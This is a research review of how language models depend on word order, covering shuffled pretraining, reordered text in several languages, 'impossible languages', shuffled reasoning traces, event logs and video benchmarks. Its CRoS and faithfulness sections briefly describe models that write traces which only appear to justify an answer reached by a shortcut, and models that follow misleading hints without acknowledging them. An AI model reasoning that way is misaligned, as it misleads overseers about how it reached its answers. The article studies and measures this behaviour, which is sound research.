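Pre-training on shuffled sentences lowered scores on COPA and MultiRC by an average of 1.75 points, similar to the GLUE results. On the other six tasks, the average loss was 8.1 points, even though fine-tuning used sentences in normal order. The loss on WinoGrande was 7.2 points, which is more than half of the normal model's advantage over guessing (50%).

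Pronouns are hard for the shuffled model, probably because their meaning can depend on word order. If Sid explains a theory to Mark but "he" fails to convince "him", either name could fit either pronoun, so a reader needs to know who did the explaining. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve with superficial clues, probably including many that could be answered from a bag of words.

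Sinha and colleagues had suggested that their results might show a need for harder tests, so the two studies conflict less than their titles imply. Pre-training on shuffled sentences is enough for most of GLUE, either because the tasks depend little on word order or because fine-tuning can teach it. On several harder tasks, fine-tuning doesn't make up for the order information missing from pre-training.

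### Why shuffling at test time and in training can disagree

Researchers can shuffle text at test time to study a trained model, or during pre-training to find out whether the model needs normal order at that stage to do well later.

A model can fail on shuffled test sentences merely because they are unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues saw a related effect when they fine-tuned models on shuffled examples and tested them on ordinary ones. On CoLA, MRPC and RTE, the model pre-trained on shuffled text did better than the one pre-trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that the latter model represents shuffled and ordinary sentences very differently, so what it learns from one kind transfers poorly to the other.

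A small loss from shuffled pre-training does not mean that the final model ignores order. Shuffled pre-training lowered the score on PAWS by less than 5 points, but the model could only score that high by distinguishing different orders of the same words. Reordering its test sentences would therefore probably lower its score a lot.

The same kind of test-time shuffle can have very different effects on different tasks. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026), models had to predict a hidden word, and a full shuffle reduced their accuracy almost to zero. Pham and colleagues had used models of the same family, but a film review can keep its sentiment in almost any word order, while the identity of a missing word depends much more on its neighbours.

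### Can models put the words back in order?

A model can do well on shuffled text by working out the original order, so it helps to know how well models can do this. This is hard to measure with sentences because the same words often have several acceptable orders. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with OrderProbe, a benchmark of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. For each expression, a model receives all 23 wrong orders, one at a time, and has to restore the right order and explain what the expression means.

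Without written reasoning, twelve language models restored 12% to 31% of the expressions, while people restored 46.5% to 88.6%, depending on the script. Picking one of the other 23 orders at random would be right about 4% of the time. Reasoning step by step before answering usually helped, but by very different amounts. It raised accuracy from 20% to 62% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 23% to 38% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 16% to 13% for Qwen-3-8B. Kang and colleagues ran these tests between October 2025 and January 2026, so newer models may do considerably better.

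A model can sometimes explain an expression without restoring its order. *Qing guo qing cheng*, literally "topple state, topple city", describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. Given these characters in the wrong order, DeepSeek-V3 explained the figurative meaning, while Qwen-3-8B wrote about the destruction of states and cities. A test that checked only the explanation would miss many ordering errors.

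The models did much better in Simplified Chinese (25%) than in Korean (6%), where a single written syllable often has no clear meaning of its own. This suggests that they rely on the meanings of individual characters to rebuild the expression. They also did better on common expressions, so memory helps, though they often failed on those too. To test the role of memory, Kang and colleagues added invented expressions, and accuracy on these was slightly lower. But an invented expression has no customary order to recognise, so failing to restore it is weaker evidence of a problem with order.

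These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that GPT-2 gave the true order of seven tokens the highest probability in 83% of cases, but the two tasks differ. GPT-2 had the preceding text as context and only had to score each order, whereas OrderProbe gives no context and requires the model to find and write the answer. A model may therefore repair a shuffled sentence in a familiar passage even if it does badly on OrderProbe.

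### Languages with freer word order

Most of the early studies used English. Russian, like Czech, often marks who did what with word endings, so a model might perform better on shuffled Russian than on shuffled English. Feldman and colleagues tested this in five languages with two multilingual models related to BERT. They hid one content word in each sentence and then reordered the sentence, so the models had to predict the same word whatever the order.

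They reordered sentences in three ways: shuffling all words, shuffling only content words such as nouns and verbs, and swapping grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. The table shows how often XLM-R, the newer of the two models, predicted the hidden word exactly.

| Language | Original order | All words shuffled | Content words shuffled | Linked words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
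| English | 30.3% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 7.9% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| German | 33.8% | 1.3% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

Russian fared no better than English. The models did use word endings, since replacing every word with its dictionary form lowered XLM-R's accuracy in Russian from 29.3% to 12.6%, though the word it had to predict was then also in dictionary form. But the endings didn't make up for the lost order. Free-order languages as a group also showed no clear advantage in the models trained from scratch on scrambled parliamentary speeches, described earlier.

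Swapping linked words usually did more harm than shuffling content words, which Feldman and colleagues take as a sign that the order of linked words is especially important. But the swaps also moved more words, which may partly explain the greater harm. In English, they changed the position of 46% of words, compared with 16% for the content-word shuffle.

A full shuffle is also a poor test of free word order, because even Russian doesn't allow every order. Shuffling can separate a preposition from its noun or move a word into the wrong clause. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their results mix the effect of losing word order with the effect of badly formed sentences.

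In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) reordered the words in 1,319 school maths problems in Hindi and Malayalam while trying to keep the sentences well formed. Both languages normally put the verb last but allow other orders, especially in speech. A language model first grouped words that belong together, such as "in the field" or "is playing". A program then shuffled the groups within each sentence without moving them past punctuation or certain conjunctions. The correct answer should stay the same, so a model that understands the problem should still find it.

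All six models did worse on the reordered problems. When the models reasoned step by step without worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 84.0% to 73.6% in Hindi and from 84.5% to 75.0% in Malayalam. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 56.6% to 25.4% in Hindi. On multiple-choice science questions in Hindi, two Gemma models lost only about 2 to 4 points. Linking one number to the wrong object can make the answer to a maths problem wrong, but a model can often misread a detail in a science question and still answer correctly.

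The drop measures the effect of order alone only if the reordering preserved the meaning. Nhayakkat and colleagues checked this by having a language model rate the problems and by computing the cosine similarity between the original and reordered versions. For Hindi, one embedding model gave an average similarity of 98.5% after the careful reordering and 87.3% after a fully random one. For Malayalam, the same model gave 89.4% and 88.8%, which are too close to show that the careful reordering kept the meaning. Testing Malayalam speakers on the same problems would be much more convincing.

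Nhayakkat and colleagues also looked at where the reasoning went wrong, using problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved only in the original order. They used activation patching, copying activations from the original problem into the reordered one. This most often restored the correct answer when they copied activations for phrases that link an object to a quantity, such as "five apples". Reordering therefore seems to disturb how the model connects quantities with objects.

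These models are sensitive to order where they ideally shouldn't be, the opposite of the fault Pham and colleagues described. Much of this sensitivity may come from unfamiliarity, since the reordered sentences are more typical of speech than of the written text that makes up most of the training data.

### Impossible languages

Researchers can also train a model from scratch on reordered text and measure how well it learns. Much of this work responds to an argument by Noam Chomsky and other linguists that people are born with constraints that make some languages impossible for them to learn. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in 2023 that language models, by contrast, are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

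Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on the reordered versions of English described earlier, which no human community would plausibly speak. All were harder to predict than normal English. Shuffling within small windows hurt prediction less than fixed permutations did, and reversal hurt it only slightly. They concluded that GPT-2 learns natural languages more easily than impossible ones, and suggested that this is because words that help predict each other are usually close together in natural text.

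Two later studies extended the experiment to other languages and reached different conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on the same content in 12 languages. Throughout training, every language was easier to predict than its own reordered versions, except that the difference between Italian and Italian with neighbouring tokens swapped was not statistically significant. But natural and impossible languages overlapped in difficulty. For example, natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder to predict than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. Yang and colleagues interpret these results as a mild preference for natural languages, weaker than the one people have.

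In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned each of nine languages and its impossible versions about equally well, and sometimes learned the impossible version better. Its performance also differed more between natural languages than between a language and its impossible versions. They conclude that GPT-2 lacks the biases that make such languages impossible for people.

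The choice of units may explain part of the disagreement. Kallini and colleagues reordered tokens, as did Yang and colleagues. In the parliamentary speeches, reordering tokens did more harm than reordering whole words. Ziv and colleagues treated each word as one token, so words stayed whole. They also included very mild changes, such as swapping only the first and third words of a sentence, which leave little to relearn.

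Jia and colleagues tested larger models and reported in November 2026 that moving every second token to the end of the sentence raised perplexity by 30% for GPT-2, 15% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 10% for a Qwen model with 14 billion. They argue that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, so these models can master an impossible language as long as its sentences can still be decoded. Their position is closer to Chomsky's view that models can learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

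Their evidence for this is limited, because the larger models had already learned ordinary English before this training. The figures for Qwen also look too low. If a sentence has ten different tokens in random order, even a predictor given those tokens in advance, but not their order, cannot average a perplexity below about 4.5. Jia and colleagues report 3.4 for the largest Qwen model on randomly shuffled text. Very short sentences could explain this, as could counting tokens that are trivial to predict, such as padding. In either case, the percentages for Qwen may understate the effect of reordering.

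### Does difficulty of learning show that a model uses order?

Worse prediction on shuffled text doesn't show that a model uses word order, because shuffling can make text harder to predict even for a model that ignores the order of the words it has read. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "the dog barked" and "the cat meowed", and both are equally common. A predictor given only the bag of preceding words does as well as any predictor can. It predicts "the" with certainty, gives "dog" and "cat" equal probability, and then predicts the last word with certainty, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit per sentence.

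If we shuffle every sentence at random, each has six possible orders, and the uncertainty rises to 1 + log₂ 6 ≈ 3.6 bits. The shuffled language is much harder to predict, but the predictor never used the order of the preceding words in either language. If we reverse every sentence instead, the uncertainty stays at 1 bit.

A fixed permutation for each sentence length creates a similar problem. When a model reads from left to right, the sentence's length isn't available at the start, so the model can't determine which permutation applies. Yang and colleagues suggest this is one reason such languages are harder to learn than those shuffled within small windows.

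Yang and colleagues also found that unnatural text can be easier to predict than natural text. They rearranged the noun phrases in a text into one fixed order, and some of the orders they tested occur in no known language, such as "books three the interesting". Average perplexity was lower than for the original text in all four languages they tested, though the difference was clear only in English. Natural languages allow some variation in the order of these phrases, and a strict rule removes it. Perplexity therefore partly measures how regular a text is, even when its word order is unnatural.

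Equal difficulty also does not mean that a model ignores order, since a model that learns English and reversed English equally well may use order in both. Ziv and colleagues' results are evidence that GPT-2 adapts easily to different orders, which is almost the opposite of treating a sentence as a bag of words.

To find out whether a trained model uses order, researchers have to test how order affects its predictions. Kallini and colleagues came close to this with a language in which a marker for singular or plural follows four words after each verb. A model can't tell from the bag of preceding words how far back the verb was, so it needs order to place the marker reliably. GPT-2 learned to expect the marker in the right place, which shows that it used order. It expected the marker less strongly than in a version where the marker directly followed the verb, so the rule that required counting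 was harder to learn.

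## What shuffled reasoning steps show

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Suppose a model has to add up all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It could write:

1. In base b, 17 means b + 7.
2. In base b, 97 means 9b + 7.
3. 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56.
4. b + 7 is greater than 16, so it is 28 or 56, and b is 21 or 49.
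5. The sum is 21 + 49 = 70.

The order of steps may matter a lot when a model produces a trace or learns from one, even if it hardly matters when the model reads one. In a finished trace, all the results are already there, and the model can find the 70 wherever step 5 stands. When the model produces a trace, it writes from left to right, so it needs the result of step 3 before it can write step 4. In training, it learns to predict each step from the question and the steps before it, so shuffled traces would train it to write step 5 before step 3.

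### Reading a shuffled trace

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1-671B read reasoning traces. Each model first wrote its own traces, then had to answer the question with those traces supplied either intact or altered. The main test was AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. They collected ten traces per problem from each model.

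A model that is free to keep writing can solve the problem again. When given no trace, DeepSeek solved 46% of the AIME items this way and OLMo 28%. Chen and colleagues therefore forced an immediate answer by ending the prompt with "Thus, the answer is". Both models then scored 0% when given no trace.

| Version of the trace (AIME 2025) | OLMo | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
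| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Words shuffled within each line | 72.0% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| All words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Words replaced by random ones | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| No trace | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the lines made almost no difference, and OLMo and DeepSeek did about as well even with all the words shuffled. OLMo's base version, which had no training in following instructions or reasoning, scored 78.3% with shuffled words. This suggests the tolerance for shuffling comes from pre-training.

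GPT-OSS, however, was clearly sensitive to word order. It scored 90.6% when words were shuffled only within their lines and 62.2% when they were shuffled anywhere, although both versions contain the same words.

On CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems, line shuffling lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek, although the paper's summary gives a loss of less than 0.5 points in all three domains it tested. Shuffling all words lowered OLMo's CodeElo accuracy from 55.9% to 0.3%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, line shuffling lowered OLMo's accuracy by 2.5 points and didn't lower the other two models' accuracy, while shuffling all words lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points across the three models. Programming may be more sensitive to shuffling because a program, unlike the single-number answer to an AIME problem, depends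 on the exact order of its symbols.

### Can the models simply read off the answer?

The base problem above comes from Chen and colleagues, who print one of the traces for it. That trace contains the answer, 70, seven times, often next to the word "answer" or "sum", so a model could find it without following the argument.

The random-word control doesn't rule this out. It replaced each word with one drawn according to the word frequencies of "the reasoning chain". If those frequencies came from the same trace, a word that occurred seven times in a long trace would be missing from the random version only about 0.1% of the time. The random version would then be almost the same bag of words as the shuffled one, and it would be hard to explain why accuracy fell to between 0% and 3.3%. The frequencies more likely came from many traces combined, so most words specific to the problem disappeared.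 In that case, the control shows that the models need words from the right trace, but the answer may be the most important of those words.

In a more direct control, Chen and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with a block symbol. They ran this control only with GPT-OSS on AIME, and in the same runs they also hid all letters, removed the question and shuffled the lines.

| What the model couldn't see | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
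|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Answer | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| Letters | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| Letters and answer | 68.1% | 51.8% |
| Question | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Question and answer | 63.7% | 65.7% |
| Question and letters | 92.8% | 54.0% |
| Question, letters and answer | 18.8% | 3.6% |

Hiding the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so some of the success came from reading the answer in the trace. But GPT-OSS still got 73.3% right, and then shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by only another 2 points, which is within the margin of error. This is decent evidence that the model can use a shuffled trace for more than finding a stated answer, though it may not have to do much more. In the example, hiding the 70 leaves "21+49" in place, so the model needs only one addition to get the answer. A stricter control would also hide the last intermediate values.

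The table also shows that order matters once other clues are gone. With the question and all letters hidden, GPT-OSS found the answer 92.8% of the time in ordered traces but only 54.0% in shuffled ones, although the answer was visible in both. Without words like "answer", the model probably relied on position to tell which of many numbers was the final result. In ordinary traces, the words and the question also provide this information, so order looks unnecessary.

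The most striking result comes from shuffling all the words, but this condition was not tested with the answer hidden. OLMo and DeepSeek's high scores could come largely from recognising the answer among the shuffled words. If the shuffle split the text only at spaces, it would also have left compact expressions such as "21+49" intact.

Chen and colleagues also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. GPT-OSS still scored 91.3% on ordered traces, but its accuracy on line-shuffled ones fell from 90.9% to 86.3%. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't just choose the most frequent candidate. That seems right, but the false answer was the same for every problem and unrelated to the calculations, so it was easy to reject. A wrong answer that fitted some of the intermediate results would have been a much harder test.

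Other evidence suggests that models forced to answer AIME problems immediately depend heavily on the answer stated in the trace they are given. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models traces written by stronger ones, revealing a tenth of each trace at a time. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. The answer usually appears just when the reasoning is complete, so the 94.5% figure can't fully separate reliance on the stated answer from reliance on the completed reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer even when the models had to answer immediately, because they could often draw on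 what they already knew.

### Learning from shuffled traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, studied training instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct maths reasoning traces written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. A third model split each trace into steps at points of backtracking, self-checking or a change of direction. The researchers then made several altered versions of the traces and trained a new copy of Qwen on each. At test time, each copy wrote its own reasoning.

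| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Original | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 33.3% | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |

With all the steps shuffled, training raised average accuracy by only about 2 points instead of 12. The drop on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 23.3%, amounts to only five of the 30 problems, but accuracy also fell from 89.2% to 81.8% on a test with 500 problems. These drops occurred even though the researchers left the worked solution at the end of each training example in order.

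The model trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers full of phrases typical of reasoning. But more than 92% of its answers began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to earlier calculations that didn't exist. It had learned to imitate single steps but not to build each one on the one before.

The model still performed well with a surprising number of wrong digits in the traces, but putting the steps in the wrong order did much more harm. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters for learning and the content of its steps matters little. The claim about content is too strong, since replacing all digits at random lowered the average to 2.7%.

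*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes using this difference between reading and learning to stop others from training models on published traces. The method rewrites each trace to put every partial conclusion before its derivation. People can still read the result easily, and often prefer it, but a model that imitates it has to state conclusions before working them out.

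### Steps and premises that can change places

Some changes of order leave an argument valid. In the base problem, steps 1 and 2 can be swapped because neither uses the other's result. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* used such swaps to create extra training data for three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It used three sets of logic problems in which the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises.

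Training on additional copies of the problems with their premises shuffled raised average accuracy by 8 to 14 points on problems in their original order. The gain also appeared when the number of training steps was equal, so extra training doesn't explain it. The premises in these problems are independent statements, and shuffling them teaches a model that their order doesn't affect the answer.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a solution to each problem and listed which earlier steps each step used. A program then generated only orders in which every step came after the steps it used. Adding these reordered solutions raised average accuracy by about 2 to 3 points.

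The study also tested random step orders that ignored the dependencies. Valid orders gave better results in 15 of 18 comparisons across models and tests, with an average advantage of 1.9 points. The study measures how freely a solution's steps can move by dividing the number of valid orders by the number of possible orders. The five steps of the base problem have two valid orders out of 120, which gives 0.017. In FOLIO, one of the three datasets, half of the solutions scored below 0.1, and valid orders had an average advantage of 3.1 points. In the other two datasets, more solutions had steps that could move freely, and the advantage was 1.4 and 1.1 points. Three datasets are too few to establish that the advantage shrinks as steps can move more freely, but we would expect this if the harm comes from broken dependencies.

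These findings are compatible with both earlier ones. With shuffled premises or a valid step order, a model still has everything it needs for the next step, so it can learn from these examples. A random order often puts a step before a result it needs, which is harmful when a model learns to write such traces. A model that only reads the finished trace can look back at any line, so the result is still available to it.

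*Shuffled OPSD* (2026) trains a model on its own attempts, with feedback from a teacher that also sees a reference solution. Shuffling the words of the training problems improved results on unshuffled problems, but keeping the reference solution in order still worked better than shuffling it.

Even without special training, strong models can be fairly insensitive to the order of premises. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling statements about which objects are in front of or behind others changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the statements lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, although the correct answers stayed the same. But *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that the order of clauses significantly affected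 reasoning models in every family of logic problems it tested. In one family, a random order helped, perhaps because it separated related clauses that had misled the models when together.

### Shuffling as a test of confidence scores

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers with their reasoning traces and keep the one in which the model seems most confident. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, asked whether such confidence reflects sound reasoning or only fluent sentences. They sampled ten answers per question from each of three models and scored them with measures based on token probabilities. They then shuffled the sentences of each trace, rescored the answers and checked whether the selected ones were still as accurate.

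Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy went from 51.8% to 50.1% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.0% to 30.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.4% to 34.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. These averages come from the paper's table. The averages in its text differ, but they also show only small changes. Scoring each step without access to the earlier ones had similarly small effects.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Selection depends only on which of the ten answers scores highest, so shuffling could lower all ten scores a great deal without changing the choice. The test can also detect a loss only where choosing by confidence works better than choosing at random. Phi scored 21.7% on GPQA-Diamond before any shuffling, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The effect was sometimes larger where accuracy started higher, as when Qwen's accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 52.0% to 44.4%. Still,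 the results suggest that choosing by confidence usually doesn't depend much on whether the steps follow from one another.

Kim and Kim propose correcting the scores by subtracting half of the confidence that remains when the model can't see the question or the earlier steps. They report that this selects better answers, but in their table comparing the two methods, the corrected score did slightly worse on all five benchmarks with unaltered traces.

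### Rewarding traces that depend on order

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, use shuffling as a training signal. Models often learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. A model can earn this reward even if it settles on the answer by a shortcut and writes a trace that only appears to justify it. CRoS therefore adds a reward for traces whose order matters to the answer:

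F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(s̃ⱼ)

Here s is the trace, s̃ⱼ is one of M scrambled versions, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer given the question and the trace. If ℓ is −0.1 for the original trace and averages −0.5 for the scrambled versions, F is 0.4. Each line counts as a step. The method uses two random scrambles per trace, each with a Kendall's tau of at most 0.3 relative to the original order, so that the order changes substantially. A frozen copy of the model, saved before the training, computes the probabilities. Among correct answers to the same question, those with higher F receive a larger reward.

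The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on a logic task and a number puzzle, rewarding it for relying on its reasoning trace, then tested it on five other tasks with 100 problems each. It scored 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when training rewarded only correct answers and 43.8% for the best of four other methods that reward reliance on the trace. With 500 problems per task, its advantage over training that rewarded only correct answers shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3.

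Yu and colleagues also inserted hints that suggested a wrong answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to it. After training with CRoS, the trace acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of these cases, compared with 20.2% before training and 18.8% after ordinary training. Under a stricter criterion that counted only explicit mentions, CRoS still had the higher rate, at 26.0% compared with 13.3%.

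However, the model also followed misleading hints more often, 21.8% of the time with CRoS and 13.9% with ordinary training. Multiplying these rates by the shares of unacknowledged hints suggests that the model followed a hint without acknowledging it roughly 14% of the time with CRoS and 11% with ordinary training. With CRoS, the model acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed, but it may not have followed fewer hints without acknowledging them. It also refused unanswerable questions less often.

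### Is order dependence a sign of faithful reasoning?

A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. The idea behind CRoS is that if the steps contributed to the answer, shuffling them should make that answer less likely. But a model can rely completely on its trace without relying on the order of the steps. When OLMo had to answer AIME problems immediately, it scored 0% without a trace and 78% with the trace, whether or not the lines were shuffled. Shuffling may still have made its answers less probable, but a measure based on order would miss most of the model's reliance on the trace.

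The problem is greater when steps can be swapped without weakening the argument. Suppose a trace checks the bases 21 and 49 separately and uses both results. The argument is equally good with the two checks in either order, so a model that reasons well need not change its answer when they are swapped. CRoS scrambles lines at random without checking which ones depend on each other. It compares only answers to the same question, which removes differences between problems, but it could still favour a needlessly sequential trace over an equally sound one with independent parts.

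Order can also matter in ways that have little to do with reasoning. If a trace first gives the answer as 56 and later corrects it to 70, shuffling the lines may hide which number came last. The probability of 70 then falls even if nothing in the trace justified either number. Shuffled traces are also unusual text, which alone may make a model less certain. In CRoS, the frozen model is used to measure the effect, so a high score doesn't directly show that the model in training used the trace.

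The main alternatives also have problems. Some methods cut the trace short and reward the model if its answer changes. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way wrote traces averaging only 316 to 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 after ordinary training, and often left out the derivation of the answer. Another method inserts mistakes into the trace and rewards the model if its answer changes. This method reduced the share of traces with self-correction from 18% to 12%, presumably because a model that corrects the inserted mistakes loses the reward.

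A sounder test would compare reorderings that preserve the dependencies between steps with reorderings that break them, moving the lines about equally far in both cases. If the answer becomes much less likely only when a dependency is broken, the strangeness of shuffled text is a poor explanation for the drop. The test should also hide the final answer and the last values that lead to it, since a model can otherwise find them in any order. Even then, a null result wouldn't show that the trace is unfaithful, because a model may be able to put the steps together whatever their order. Changing an intermediate value and checking whether the answer changes accordingly would test more directly whether the model relies on the steps. Using the result of that test as a reward, however, could give the model an incentive to stop correcting mistakes.

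## Event logs, video and agent trajectories

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening web pages or editing files. Its trajectory is the record of its observations, its actions and their results. Other models may read this record later, for example to check the agent's work or to find a past task similar to a new one.

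Shuffling can easily make a trajectory impossible. A result may come before the action that produced it, or the agent may edit a file before creating it. If a trajectory has six actions, each followed by its result, and a program shuffles the 12 entries, the chance that every result still directly follows its own action is one in 665,280. As with illegal moves in a shuffled game, a model may react to the impossible record rather than to the change of order itself.

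Event logs and video raise similar problems, and researchers have tested the effect of order on them more directly.

### Event logs

An event log lists events, such as a bank client's card payments, with their times and details. *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models on ten datasets of event logs and other timed measurements. The models had to assign one label to each whole sequence, such as whether a hospital patient died.

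Osin and colleagues first shuffled only the test sequences, keeping the last event in place because some models predict from the final state. They also replaced the timestamps with random increasing ones, which keeps the order but changes the spacing. Finally, they removed the timestamps and retrained a GRU, a gated recurrent network, on ordered and on shuffled sequences. The table shows the change in the GRU's score as a percentage of its original score.

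| Dataset | What the GRU predicts | Test sequences shuffled | Retrained without times | Retrained without times on shuffled sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | Which digit a recording represents | −46.9% | 0.0% | −1.3% |
| ElectricDevices | Type of device | −69.5% | 0.0% | −16.0% |
| Pendulum (simulated) | Air resistance | −76.1% | −59.4% | −63.9% |
| MIMIC-III | Death of a patient | −4.2% | −0.3% | −1.3% |
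| PhysioNet 2012 | Death of a patient | −1.5% | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| BPI17 | Acceptance of a loan offer | −4.5% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Taobao | Whether a shopper will buy | −0.7% | −3.9% | −1.5% |
| MBD | What a bank client will buy | −0.1% | −0.9% | −1.0% |
| Retail | Customer's age group | −2.3% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Age | Client's age group | −1.2% | −0.4% | +0.6% |

A model trained on ArabicDigits can depend on order much more than the task requires. A GRU trained on the original sequences had an accuracy of 97.5% on those sequences and about 52% on shuffled ones, but a GRU trained on shuffled sequences reached about 96%. The bag of measurements is therefore nearly enough for this task. A simpler network that received only aggregated events scored 76%, and using it as the order-free baseline would have made order seem to add more than 20 percentage points.

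Order matters more clearly for ElectricDevices, where the GRU's accuracy fell from 74% to about 62% even after retraining. For Pendulum, timing seems to matter more than sequence. Removing timestamps lowered accuracy from 68% to about 28%, and shuffling as well lowered it only slightly further, to about 25%.

On the other seven datasets, which come from hospitals, banks, shops and a loan process, retraining on shuffled sequences changed the score by at most about 1.5%. The score rose slightly in two cases, and Osin and colleagues suggest that shuffling may have helped by giving the network more varied examples. Of these seven datasets, they say only MIMIC-III clearly needs order, and the drop in its score was small.

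The percentages make some losses look smaller than they are. Five of the datasets use ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On BPI17, shuffling the test sequences lowered the GRU's score from 0.754 to about 0.720, which is 4.5% of its score but 13% of its advantage over guessing.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on order. On Retail, a standard transformer scored 53.6% and ConvTran, a transformer designed for time series, scored 53.4%. When the test sequences were shuffled, the standard transformer lost 0.1% of its score and ConvTran lost 29%. ConvTran had evidently learned to depend on order, though this did not make it more accurate than the standard transformer.

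Shuffling didn't lower the standard transformer's score on Pendulum either, although it scored 66% there and the network with aggregated events scored only 19%. This is probably because each event carried its timestamp, so the transformer could still recover the order after the shuffle. Osin and colleagues note that the transformer's score did not drop wherever it used no position encodings.

The random timestamps mainly affected the same datasets. Osin and colleagues tested them on PrimeNet and mTAND, two models with special components for handling time. On Pendulum, the models' scores fell by 66% and 57%. On each of the seven hospital and business datasets, the scores fell by less than 1%, so the models made little use of the exact spacing of events there.

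A newer benchmark shows how a shuffle can accidentally change more than order. *TRACTA* (Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo, 2026) simulated 200 military-style operations, each with 96 events such as cyber disruptions and supply delays. A program converted the events into a running record of damage to 20 capabilities, which small recurrent networks read eight time steps at a time. One task was to detect whether a given pattern of damage was present at the end of the window. Another, called early warning, was to predict whether it would be present 3, 6 or 12 steps later.

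Shuffling lowered the average F1 score from 0.785 to 0.542 in the detection task and from 0.686 to 0.675 in the early-warning task. Romei de Socio and colleagues warn that the two shuffles were different. For early warning, they reordered the eight steps inside each window. For detection, they shuffled all 96 steps of the operation and then cut out the windows, so a window could contain steps from any time, even the future. On average, such a window keeps less than one of its original eight steps, so the large drop in detection can't be attributed to order.

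The small drop in early warning doesn't show that event order was unimportant either, because each step's input includes the damage accumulated so far. This summarises earlier events, and the networks could use it wherever the step stood in the window. When the networks classified whole operations, shuffling the steps lowered F1 from 0.787 to 0.731, but this difference is uncertain because the test set contained only 30 operations.

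### Video benchmarks that hardly need order

Models that answer questions about a video usually receive a sample of its frames. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) shuffled these frames for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open models. Scores on widely used benchmarks barely changed and sometimes rose. GPT-4o also answered up to 50% of the questions in two benchmarks without the video.

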